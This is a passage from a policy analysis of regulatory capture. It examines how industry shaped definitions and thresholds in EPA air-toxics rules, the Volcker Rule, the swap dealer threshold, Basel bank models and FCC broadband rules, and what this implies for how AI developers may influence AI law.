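The EPA reasonably argued that a unit's main function should decide how it was classified, and that recovering energy was the best sign of that function. Sugar mills, for example, burn cane residue to produce the heat that refines the sugar, and most people would call that residue a fuel. Many boilers also burn small amounts of waste alongside ordinary fuel. But under this test, units that captured heat only from their exhaust gases fell under neither the incinerator rule nor the boiler rule. In 2004 the EPA proposed closing this gap, which it called unintended,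 but then postponed the change because it had not yet assessed the effects.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), industry and utility groups joined the case to defend the EPA's definition, while New Jersey, New York, Maine and the District of Columbia supported the environmental groups. The D.C. Circuit held that the word "any" in the statute ruled out the EPA's narrower definition. The EPA argued that it was free to define "commercial or industrial waste" because Congress had not. The judges answered that a phrase can be clear without a definition. One of the statute's four exceptions already covered certain small power plants, so Congress knew how to exempt energy recovery when it wanted to. The court said the EPA's distinction "may well be reasonable" but was not the one Congress had made. All three judges agreed on this, although one would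 have left the rules in force while the EPA rewrote them.

The majority struck down the boiler rule as well, because the definition also determined which units' data went into the limits. The environmental groups said thousands of units would move from one category to the other. Suppose a category contains 100 incinerators, and the best 12 emit an average of 2 grams of a pollutant per hour. The floor is then 2 grams. If 100 boilers join the category, the floor becomes the average of the best 24 of 200 units. The floor becomes twice as strict for everyone if those 24 average 1 gram, and looser if they average 3 grams. Deciding which plants a rule covers can therefore change the limits for plants whose status nobody disputes.

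The argument then moved to the term "solid waste", which the Clean Air Act does let the EPA define. The agency's *Identification of Non-Hazardous Secondary Materials That Are Solid Waste* (2011) sorted units by whether the material they burned was solid waste. The EPA settled further objections to the incinerator rule in *Commercial and Industrial Solid Waste Incineration Units* (2013). In *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), the D.C. Circuit still ruled against boiler limits that the agency had calculated without considering every source in the relevant subcategories.

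Under Carpenter and Moss's three-step test, this case comes close to showing capture but does not prove it. The EPA's definition departed from the statute in a way that industry defended in court. But an unlawful definition can still be good policy, and the judges did not decide whether this one was. The last step is even harder to establish, because the record described here doesn't show that a company asked for the energy-recovery test or caused the EPA to adopt it.

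### What carries over to AI

AI law also uses industry practice as a benchmark, as in the European Commission's 10²³ threshold and California's reference to industry best practices. If a regulator went further and required every developer to match the safety testing of the best few, it would need those developers' results, as the EPA needed emissions data. It would also have to decide which companies to compare, and a narrow category might leave out the most careful developer and lower the standard for the rest.

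Environmental groups were able to defeat the EPA's definition because Congress had written "any". A court would have less basis for overturning the Commission's reading of "significant generality", because that phrase leaves so much to judgement.

Air pollution is easier for outsiders to measure than the properties of an AI model. An inspector can put an instrument in a smokestack, and mercury emissions have an agreed unit of measurement. The EPA also had sources besides the companies. Wagner and colleagues counted more than 20 commissioned contractor studies per rule on average, and some states supplied permits they had already issued, which showed what working equipment could achieve. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is released, but they can't measure its training compute from the finished product or see how its developer uses it in-house. There is also no agreed unit for dangerous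 capability. An AI regulator with the EPA's budget and staff would probably still depend more on the companies it regulates than the EPA did.

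## Financial rules: who defined a swap dealer, a proprietary trade and a bank's risk

Financial regulators often have to judge things that nobody outside a firm can see directly, such as a trader's reason for buying a bond or the chance that a borrower will default. In this respect, they resemble AI regulators more than the EPA does.

### Proprietary trading and market making

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis, barred banks from proprietary trading, which means betting their own money on short-term price changes. The ban is usually called the Volcker Rule, after Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who championed it. Banks may still make markets, which means buying and selling to serve their customers. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $10 million of bonds and has no immediate buyer. A bank buys them, holds them for two weeks and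 sells them to an insurer at a higher price. The records could look identical whether the bank bought the bonds to serve its customers, which is market making, or because it expected the price to rise, which is proprietary trading.

Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) describes how much of the ban on proprietary trading Congress left open. The ban covered positions taken mainly to sell "in the near term", a phrase the Act did not define, and it had nine exceptions. Separate proprietary trading desks brought in only about 3 per cent of banks' revenue, and several banks were already closing theirs. Most of the rule's effect therefore depended on how five federal agencies classified trades elsewhere in the banks.

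Some of the gaps had little to do with expertise. Senator Scott Brown, whose vote the bill needed, reportedly won two changes for financial companies in his state, Massachusetts. One let banks put up to 3 per cent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

The agencies chose to log their meetings on the Act from the day it became law. Krawiec counted the meetings on the Volcker Rule up to its proposal in October 2011. She also coded the comments sent to the council of regulators that first studied the rule.

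| Participant | Meetings | Comment letters | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms, including asset managers and insurers | 351 | 34 | 2,685 |
| Financial trade associations and lobbyists | 33 | 26 | 4,027 |
| Law firms acting for the industry | 35 | – | – |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 | 14 | 3,465 |
| Members of Congress, and Paul Volcker | 12 | 7 | 2,651 |
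| Academics and public intellectuals | – | 12 | 1,522 |
| Private individuals | – | 1,281 | 187 |

The table leaves out about 6,550 identical letters from a campaign by public interest groups. More than half of the individuals in the table used the same text with small changes. The others wrote an average of 86 words, mostly to express anger at the banks, and gave the agencies almost no help in defining a proprietary trade.

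The public interest groups wrote long letters, and the industry's letters contained only about four times as many words in total, but its lead in meetings was 22 to one. The letters alone make the contest look much more even than it was. The meeting figures need care, because Krawiec counts each organisation present, so a single session with 27 firms adds 27 to the total. A tally in The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, which covers the period up to the final rule, lists at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with reformers, or about six to one.

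Officials might have learned more if the industry had been divided. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and could have gained from a strict rule, but Krawiec found that they argued for a narrow one because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. Large investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part.

The proposed Volcker Rule ran to 298 pages, and Public Citizen (2011), a consumer group, complained that it drew too few clear lines between market making and proprietary trading. The industry's main technical argument was about liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price. The head of the trade association SIFMA warns in The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* that investors would face higher costs and companies would find it harder to raise money. The argument had some force, since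 a bank that fears a penalty for holding bonds will buy fewer of them from customers. Occupy the SEC, a protest group that included people with finance experience, answered in Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter* that market making is profitable, so other firms would take it up.

The final rule of December 2013 limited a trading desk's holdings to what its customers could reasonably be expected to want soon, and required banks to support that estimate with an analysis of past demand. The Nation judged that the outnumbered reformers had "made a real difference". In *After Dodd-Frank* (2016), a study of the rulemaking, the political scientists Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley similarly argue that reform groups with real technical knowledge, and allies among academics and officials, kept the industry from controlling the outcome. The effect of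 their expertise is hard to separate from that of politics, because a huge trading loss at JPMorgan in 2012 had also strengthened the case for a strict rule.

The ban on proprietary trading exempted trades within the bank's own estimate of customer demand. In 2019 the agencies went further and presumed that a desk was making markets properly if it stayed within risk limits the bank had set for this purpose. Supervisors can challenge the presumption, but they have to start from the bank's own figures.

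### The swap dealer threshold

A swap is a contract to exchange payments. A company with a $10 million loan at a variable interest rate might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate on that sum and receive the variable rate in return. The $10 million is the swap's notional amount, which the two sides use to calculate payments but never hand over. Dodd-Frank made swap dealers register and follow rules on risk management and the treatment of customers. It also told regulators to exempt firms that did only a minimal amount of dealing.

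In 2010 the regulators proposed to exempt firms that dealt in up to $100 million of swaps over 12 months, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Raises Swap Dealer Threshold*. That is ten swaps like the one above. The final rule, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2012, set a long-term threshold of $3 billion and a temporary one of $8 billion, or 800 such swaps.

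The $3 billion came from a ratio that commenters had suggested. The Coalition of Physical Energy Companies, whose members stood to gain from a generous exemption, proposed 0.001 per cent of the US swap market:

0.00001 × $300 trillion = $3 billion

The regulators saw "merit" in the ratio, but they did not explain why a minimal share should be 0.001 per cent and not a tenth of that. They also admitted that nobody had complete data on the size of the market. Their broadest source was a quarterly report on banks, which listed about $221 trillion in swaps and credit derivatives. Applying the ratio to that figure gives $2.2 billion. The report left out firms other than banks but included contracts that would not count towards the threshold, so its total could have been too high or too low.

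The temporary $8 billion threshold had even less support. Commenters who wanted a fixed amount had asked for between $200 million and $3.5 billion, so the threshold was more than twice the highest request. The CFTC reasoned that the data were poor, that small dealers needed time to adjust and that $8 billion would still cover the vast majority of dealing. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, defended the figure in Compliance Week by comparing it with a market of $300 trillion.

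By 2018 the agency had much better data, because firms now had to report their swaps. Its staff estimated how many firms would have counted as dealers in 2017 at several thresholds. The estimates cover interest rate, credit, currency and equity swaps:

| Threshold | Likely dealers | Share of notional amount involving a dealer | Share of market participants who traded with a dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
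| $3 billion | 121 | 99.96% | 90.75% |
| $8 billion | 108 | 99.95% | 88.80% |
| $20 billion | 93 | 99.94% | 86.00% |
| $50 billion | 81 | 99.91% | 83.09% |
| $100 billion | 72 | 99.88% | 81.19% |

The CFTC tested no threshold below $3 billion, so the figures don't show how many firms the original $100 million threshold would have covered. Thirteen firms fell between $3 billion and $8 billion, ten of them banks or bank affiliates. Their swaps with unregistered firms came to about $19 billion, or 0.01 per cent of the market.

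The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) made the $8 billion threshold permanent. Most commenters on the threshold supported setting it at least that high. They argued that small and mid-sized banks would stop dealing if they had to register, leaving local businesses with fewer ways to protect themselves against a rise in interest rates. SVB Financial, a bank holding company, estimated that registering would cost $8 million to $10 million initially and $2 million a year after that. There was some evidence that a low threshold could drive dealers away. Dealers that sold more than $25 million of swaps a year to towns, pension funds and similar bodies already had to register, and an association of bond dealers said many mid-sized firms refused to trade with those bodies for that reason. These claims came from parties with an interest in the outcome, but they are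 plausible.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, criticised the way the CFTC measured coverage as well as the threshold itself. A few giant banks are on one side of nearly every large swap, so changing the threshold barely affects the share of notional amount covered. It has more effect on the number of customers with some protection. Lowering the threshold to $3 billion would have brought in another 680 participants, or about 2 per cent of the total, a benefit the CFTC called very limited. Yet when other commenters asked for $20 billion, the agency refused partly because 2.8 per cent of participants would lose protection. It gave similar percentages very different weight, though it also had other reasons for keeping the threshold where it was, including stability for firms that had planned around it.

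Better Markets also objected to how the staff had identified dealers. Swap reports do not record whether a firm was dealing or protecting itself against a risk, so the staff counted only firms that traded with at least ten others. They chose ten because 83 per cent of registered dealers met that test and about 97 per cent of unregistered firms did not. But the filter would miss about one registered dealer in six, and the $8 billion threshold had largely determined which firms were registered.

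The case for $8 billion was weakest for swaps on commodities such as oil and gas. The CFTC had no usable notional amounts for them, and only 86 per cent of these trades involved a registered dealer. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that had wanted a strict rule, conceded that the new data supported $8 billion for some financial swaps but asked for a lower figure for commodities. The agency declined, saying that these swaps posed less risk to the financial system and that smaller dealers might leave the market.

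Opponents may have had more effect on the rest of the 2018 proposal, which would have stopped several kinds of swap from counting towards the threshold. In *Statement of Dissent of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before the Open Commission Meeting*, Behnam (2018) objected that the agency was going beyond the threshold figure and redefining dealing. The November rule left those changes out. All the commissioners voted for it, as JD Supra reports, and Berkovitz (2018) praised its "extensive data analysis" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*. In April 2019 the agency adopted one of the omitted changes, covering swaps that banks sell alongside loans, in the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2019).

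Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this record is better evidence of influence than the EPA's boiler rule, because it shows who asked for the ratio and that regulators adopted it. It is poor evidence of harm, because later data suggest that thresholds of $3 billion and $8 billion would have had similar results for financial swaps, and even a critic of the rule partly agreed.

### Banks' own estimates of their risk

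Banks fund their loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks need, and national regulators put its standards into law. The first standard, in 1988, required capital of 8 per cent of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Almost every loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to failure. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who paid more interest for the same capital.

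In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of trading losses. Large banks objected that it was cruder than the models they already ran, and in 1996 the committee let them use those models if supervisors approved. Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended the approach to loans. A bank could now estimate each borrower's probability of default and put the estimate into the committee's formula. For a typical company loan of €100 million, a 2 per cent probability of default gives a risk weight of about 115 per cent, so the bank must hold €9.2 million of capital. If the bank estimates 1 per cent, the weight falls to 92 per cent and the capital to €7.4 million.

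There are serious arguments for this system. Banks had years of records on their borrowers that supervisors lacked, and a rule that ignores differences in risk encourages banks to take more risk. But a bank saves money whenever it underestimates its risk.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested the estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual loans in Germany. German banks began to adopt the new approach in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights. For loans under the models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. These loans defaulted more often and lost more money than the loans under standard weights, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Because the financial crisis hit both groups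 of loans, it could explain why the banks' estimates were too low, but it does not readily explain why the loans under the models did worse. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave regulators.

Large banks, which could afford to build models, benefited most. They needed less capital and took lending business from smaller banks that stayed on the standard weights. Here technical complexity hurt small firms, although concern for small firms is usually a reason given for loosening rules.

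A model can also fail without anyone intending it. In January 2012 a trading portfolio run by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was breaching the bank's limit on value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on all but the worst 5 per cent of days. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report. This ended the breach, the traders kept adding to their positions, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeller had intended, an error that probably halved the measured volatility. The office had pressed for quick approval of the model. The limit was internal rather than legal, but banks use closely related models to calculate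 the capital they need against trading losses.

### Choosing the number or supplying the instrument

Regulated firms influenced the swap dealer rule by suggesting a number. Everyone could see the threshold rise from $100 million to $8 billion, opponents could argue about it for six years, and the CFTC could have lowered it with a one-line amendment. The Basel capital requirement, however, stayed at 8 per cent while the banks' models reduced the amount of capital they had to hold. To show this, Behn and his colleagues needed confidential records of individual loans and several years of defaults.

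One rule can also involve both kinds of influence. Whether a firm reaches the $8 billion threshold depends on how it calculates notional amounts, and firms had no agreed method for options on commodities. The CFTC cites a letter from energy trade groups that wanted to multiply the quantity by the price of the option. A futures traders' group preferred a method based on the option's delta, which is how far its price moves when the price of the commodity moves by a dollar. Suppose an option on a million barrels of oil costs $2 a barrel when oil is at $60 and the delta is 0.5. The energy groups' method gives a notional amount of $2 million. If the other method multiplies quantity, oil price and delta, it gives $30 million. A firm could sell 4,000 of these options a year without exceeding the threshold under the first method, but only 266 under the second. In 2018 the agency proposed to give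 itself the power to choose a method, but it left that out of the final rule too.

Regulators can limit the damage from a company's bad risk measure if they have their own measure to compare it with. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. A bank can still underestimate its risk, but it gains nothing from an estimate below that floor. AI regulators do not yet have a standard measure of capability from which to set a similar floor for the results of developers' own tests.

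## Telecom rules: who defined broadband and information services

In the air pollution and banking rules, the largest companies mostly wanted the same thing, so few people with inside knowledge had a reason to contradict them. Telecom companies often want opposite things. A rule that helps satellite operators may shrink television stations' audiences, and both employ engineers who can explain what is wrong with the other side's figures to officials, usually at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US radio, television, telephone and cable services.

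### Three agencies and 125 rules

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) used largely the same method as the earlier air toxics study to compare three sets of rules from the early 1980s to 2009. The EPA's rules made chemical companies test their products for toxicity, those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protected workers, and the FCC's covered broadcasting.

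| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Contacts before the proposal | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| Contacts during the comment stage | 16% | 68% | 38% |
| Contacts after the comment stage | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| Comments from companies and trade groups | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Average number of issues per rule | 13 | 45 | 8 |
| Direction of changes after comments, where clear | 91% weaker | 51% stricter, 42% weaker | About two towards less regulation for each one towards more |

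The EPA negotiated most of the content with manufacturers before it published anything, and public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. Almost all the comments came from industry and hardly anyone opposed them, yet the EPA rejected 56 per cent and clearly accepted only 24 per cent. If industry had simply captured the agency, we would expect the EPA to have accepted more comments than it rejected. However, Wagner and colleagues could not rule out that the manufacturers had already won what mattered to them in the private talks.

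OSHA's record is stronger evidence against simple capture. Two-thirds of the comments came from industry, but the changes leaned slightly towards protecting workers. Unions also took part and had their own knowledge of the workplace. But the process was slow. OSHA holds trial-like hearings with witnesses and cross-examination, and the record for its formaldehyde rule alone ran to about 30,000 pages.

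Only 390 of the 3,408 rules the FCC issued between 1990 and 2007 began with a notice that contained the proposed text, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. More often, the FCC publishes open questions, takes comments, and lets participants reply to one another. It settles the points that are ready and asks further questions about the rest. Its rules on low-power FM radio, which small community stations use, took four further notices and six partial orders. Once a proceeding has a docket number, the FCC logs private contacts with outsiders.

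Wagner and colleagues found this approach more promising than the other two. Outsiders can comment before the agency commits to a draft, which they could not do at the EPA. They also face a handful of issues at a time instead of the dozens that OSHA raises. Padding a submission with weak objections is risky, because opponents will point them out in their replies.

Individuals sent 21 per cent of the FCC's comments, even after Wagner and colleagues excluded two rules that drew thousands of letters. Only one individual commented on any of the EPA's 38 rules.

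The FCC's critics see the same features as weaknesses. The legal scholar Philip Weiser argues that open questions let experienced lobbyists supply the answers in private meetings, which they then describe in the log too vaguely to be useful. Brad Bernthal, another legal scholar, adds that long proceedings without deadlines hurt start-ups most. More than half of the FCC's logged private contacts came after the comment period, when persistence and money probably matter more. The log also omits most of what happens before a docket opens, so the FCC's 9 per cent in the table is likely too low.

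### What rivals do to a definition

Two of the FCC rules that Wagner and colleagues studied in detail depended on a definition. Until 1987 the FCC classed subscription television as "broadcasting", which imposed duties on equal employment and access for political speech. Subscription companies wanted the label removed. Ordinary television stations objected because their competitors would have lighter duties, and public interest groups objected because they valued the duties. The FCC removed the label. To appease the stations, it also let them convert to subscription service without public notice or a hearing, so the public interest groups lost the hearings as well as the duties.

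The other rule set out how to predict whether a home could receive a television signal through an aerial. Homes with poor reception could get the networks by satellite, so assumptions about trees and buildings affected how many customers each industry could serve. In 2000 the FCC cut its proposed figures for signal lost to such obstacles by two-thirds. This enlarged the area where it assumed good reception and protected more of the stations' market. The satellite companies had the knowledge to contest the figures, but the result looks more like a compromise than a measurement. A federal appeals court had already criticised the FCC for "unprincipled compromises of Rube Goldberg complexity" in a dispute over who could own the rights to television reruns.

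Smaller interests sometimes won. Advocates of low-power radio beat the large broadcasters on most points, helped by an independent study of interference between stations. Broadcasters were largely united against rules on children's programmes for digital television but lost the main argument. These are only a few cases, but they are hard to explain if the industry controlled the agency.

### How fast is broadband?

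The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to decide each year whether "advanced telecommunications capability" is reaching all Americans in a reasonable and timely fashion. If it is not, the agency must act to speed up deployment. The Act says the service must be "high-speed" but sets no minimum speed, so the FCC does. Its first minimum was 200 kilobits per second. The FCC raised it to 4 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads (4/1) in 2010, to 25/3 in 2015, and to 100/20 in 2024.

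Each time the FCC raises the standard, the same network counts as broadband for fewer people. Under the 2015 standard of 25 Mbps, 55 million Americans, or 17 per cent, had no broadband available. AT&T and Verizon had argued for keeping the standard at 4 Mbps. The cable industry's trade association, NCTA, told the FCC that 25 Mbps exaggerated what a typical household needed, and that Netflix, which supported the higher figure, was relying on ultra-high-definition video that few people watched. Both sides understood internet traffic. NCTA had a point about 2015, but Netflix better anticipated how people would soon use the internet.

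By 2024 most carriers had stopped resisting the 100/20 Mbps standard, having largely met it. The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024) lists the main telephone and wireless trade associations among the standard's supporters. Congress had already written that speed into a $42.45 billion grant programme, and about 93 per cent of Americans could buy a download speed of 100 Mbps. Charter's slowest advertised plan was 300 Mbps. The FCC sets the minimum by looking at what providers sell, what common applications need and what customers buy, so the standard tends to follow what the industry already offers.

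The remaining arguments over speed tended to match what each group sold. INCOMPAS, which represents newer competitors to the big carriers, suggested 1,000 Mbps. Rural electric cooperatives wanted uploads as fast as downloads, partly because their members offered that. An equal-speed standard would have favoured companies that build fibre and disadvantaged many cable networks, whose uploads are slower. The FCC declined, citing Congress's choice of 100/20 and a lack of evidence that consumers needed more. TechFreedom, a think tank, opposed any increase and warned that it would "instantly widen the digital divide". The FCC replied that a higher standard would reveal a gap that already existed.

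### One address and a whole block

For years, the coverage figures depended more on a rule in the form carriers filled in than on the minimum speed. If a company served one address in a census block, or could readily do so, the whole block counted as served. If a cable line passed only one home in a rural block of 40, the map showed all 40 with broadband. The error was usually minor in cities, where blocks are small, but it could be large in rural areas, where some blocks cover many square miles.

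Rivals did little to correct this because most carriers benefited when an area looked served. Public subsidies went to unserved areas, so an accurate map could bring a carrier a subsidised competitor. The best-known correction came from outside the industry in 2019, when the advocacy group Free Press noticed that a small provider, BarrierFree, had claimed coverage of areas with about 62 million people. The FCC had to raise its announced count of Americans without broadband from 19.4 million to 21.3 million.

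Congress ordered better broadband maps in 2020. The FCC now collects data for individual locations, lets the public challenge them and can audit the carriers, although the carriers still supply the initial data. Using these data, the FCC found that about 7 per cent of all Americans and 28 per cent of those in rural areas lacked fixed service at 100/20 Mbps, and concluded that deployment was too slow.

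In August 2026, under a Republican chairman, the FCC reached the opposite conclusion. By then 96.9 per cent of Americans had access to fixed service at 100/20, not counting satellites (Winslow, 2026, *FCC Broadband Report Shows Rapid Expansion of High-Speed Internet*). The agency also dropped a long-term goal of 1,000 Mbps because it was not "technologically neutral", according to *FCC abolishes gigabit speed goal, suggesting it is unfair to slower technologies*. Techdirt's critique, *Trump FCC Weakens U.S. Broadband Speed Goals* (2026), describes this as another case of telecom companies and lawmakers eroding standards to hide weak competition. However, the rise in coverage alone could explain the new finding.

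The next dispute is over what "available" means. Satellite companies offer 100/20 almost everywhere, so counting their service would nearly close the gap. But Starlink's customers got those speeds only 44.7 per cent of the time, according to a test cited in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*. The FCC published estimates both with and without satellites.

### Telecommunications or information

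The 1996 Act also created a dispute that lasted more than twenty years. The Act defines "telecommunications" as carrying information that the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing it. An "information service" lets users store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications. Companies that sell telecommunications to the public are common carriers, like the old telephone companies, and must serve everyone on reasonable terms, but companies that sell information services have no such duty.

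Home internet access fits both descriptions. The provider carries data unchanged, but it also runs a lookup system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and it may store copies of popular pages close to its customers. If these functions are part of what the customer buys, the provider is selling an information service. But the Act makes an exception for functions that merely help to run a network, and if these functions fall under it, the rest of the service looks like carriage.

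In 2002 the FCC classed internet access over cable as an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, challenged the decision because it wanted the right to sell its own service over the cable companies' lines. The Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3 in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The majority thought the law was unclear about what a cable company "offers", so the courts had to accept any reasonable reading by the FCC. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the companies to a pizzeria that delivers but claims not to offer delivery, and he considered the domain name lookup system little more than routing.

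The classification later determined whether the FCC could enforce net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or slow down lawful traffic or charge websites for priority. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties of this kind on an information service, so the agency had to reclassify broadband to keep strong rules.

| Year | Decision | Internet access classed as |
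|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC decision on cable; Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 | Information service |
| 2015 | FCC with a Democratic majority; D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 | Telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC with a Republican majority; D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC with a Democratic majority | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 decision | Information service |

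The lookup system did much the same job throughout. Engineers could explain how it worked but could not settle whether a household was buying a connection or a bundle of services. Each majority chose the technical description that supported applying the law it preferred, and for years the courts accepted either description.

Judges had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until June 2024, when the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to interpret statutes for themselves. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that internet providers sell an information service because they at least let customers retrieve information stored elsewhere. The FCC had argued that websites provide that capability and internet providers only transport the data.

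The carriers won, but the history is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because broadband's classification changed with the party in power and wealthy companies stood on both sides. Netflix and other websites opposed the carriers because they feared having to pay for priority. Their support for net neutrality rules was less dependable than it looked. In 2017 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, said the company no longer needed the rules much for itself because it had grown large enough to get the deals it wanted.

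*Loper Bright* also affects any future federal AI law. Congress can still expressly let an agency adjust a definition, as the FRONTIER Act would for its thresholds. If Congress doesn't, a company that dislikes an agency's reading will have a better chance of persuading a judge to adopt the company's account of the technology.

### Would AI developers check each other?

Rivalry between companies helps most when they can withhold evidence but cannot easily fake it. Suppose an official has to choose a compute threshold, and two developers hold the same test results. If one developer wants a higher threshold and the other a lower one, the first will show the official every result that supports a higher number and the second will show the rest, so the official sees everything without employing any engineers. If both want a higher threshold, neither will show the results that support a lower one.

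AI developers disagree in public. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while technology trade groups opposed it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. A rule that makes the original developer answer for later versions of a model is a greater risk for companies that publish their models for anyone to modify than for companies that keep them on their own servers. Tests of company size also divide developers. An established developer has no reason to help a heavily funded start-up avoid the FRONTIER Act's spending test, and it knows enough about safety testing to say when the start-up is exaggerating the cost.

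Large developers' interests are much closer on internal use. They all run their own models in-house, so a broader meaning of "deploy" would give them all more to report. No large company loses customers because the definition is narrow, as television stations did when satellite operators gained ground. A developer with unusually strict controls might favour a broader rule that would burden its competitors more, but it could not show officials what happens inside another company. A television station, by contrast, can measure its own signal in a satellite customer's garden.

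AI developers lack an opponent on definitions, and one may have to come from another business. Firms that audit developers could gain from broad definitions, much as makers of pollution-control equipment stood to gain from strict mercury limits. The Illinois audit requirement will create a market for these firms, but developers will be their customers, which gives auditors a reason not to contradict them too often.

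## How developers' wording reaches AI law

A developer that wants a particular definition can file a comment, meet officials in private, write a draft of the bill, join a group that writes a code or standard, or publish a term and hope lawmakers use it. Anyone can read the comments, but the other routes mostly become public through leaks, lobbying disclosures and participants' recollections.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues collected such recollections for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

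| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts from outside the industry as out of date |
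| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's pledge to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Heavy industry comment on a federal risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down a standards body |

Only one expert raised information overload, the core of Wagner's account of capture. In nine interviews, experts described almost the reverse, in which companies give officials too little information. One example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Officials who lack such information also have to accept many of a company's claims without being able to check them.

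These counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a text. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about large companies using regulation to keep out competitors, a concern raised in only three interviews. There was also little to capture at the time, since California would not enact SB 53 for another year and a half.

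In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped how industry interferes with AI rules. They analysed 100 news stories about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Attempts to shape the public narrative were among the most common. That may partly reflect the reliance on news coverage, because journalists can report a company's public arguments much more easily than its requests in closed meetings.

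### Written comments

Of the routes by which developers' wording reaches AI law, written comments have the best data. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered the comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, each a proposed rule or a request for information that later led to a government response. From 13,698 comments, they dropped those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had marked up by hand.

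A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The other groups compare as follows at the same length:

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Approximate number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

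Businesses also relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. We would expect the opposite if companies were trying to dominate the record with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that information capture in AI probably does not happen through comments alone. They add that the thin sourcing is hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

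Part of the gap may arise because a company can send a short letter of its own and leave the legal argument to a trade association it pays for. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate.

The study also found that about half of business comments cited the business's own research at least once, and that businesses did not differ reliably from other groups. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64 per cent of those citations (75 of 117) went to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 49 per cent for civil society groups and 39 per cent for universities. This difference is suggestive at most, because the number of business citations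 is small, Tran and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and preprints are normal in AI, where they made up 42 per cent of all the research that commenters cited.

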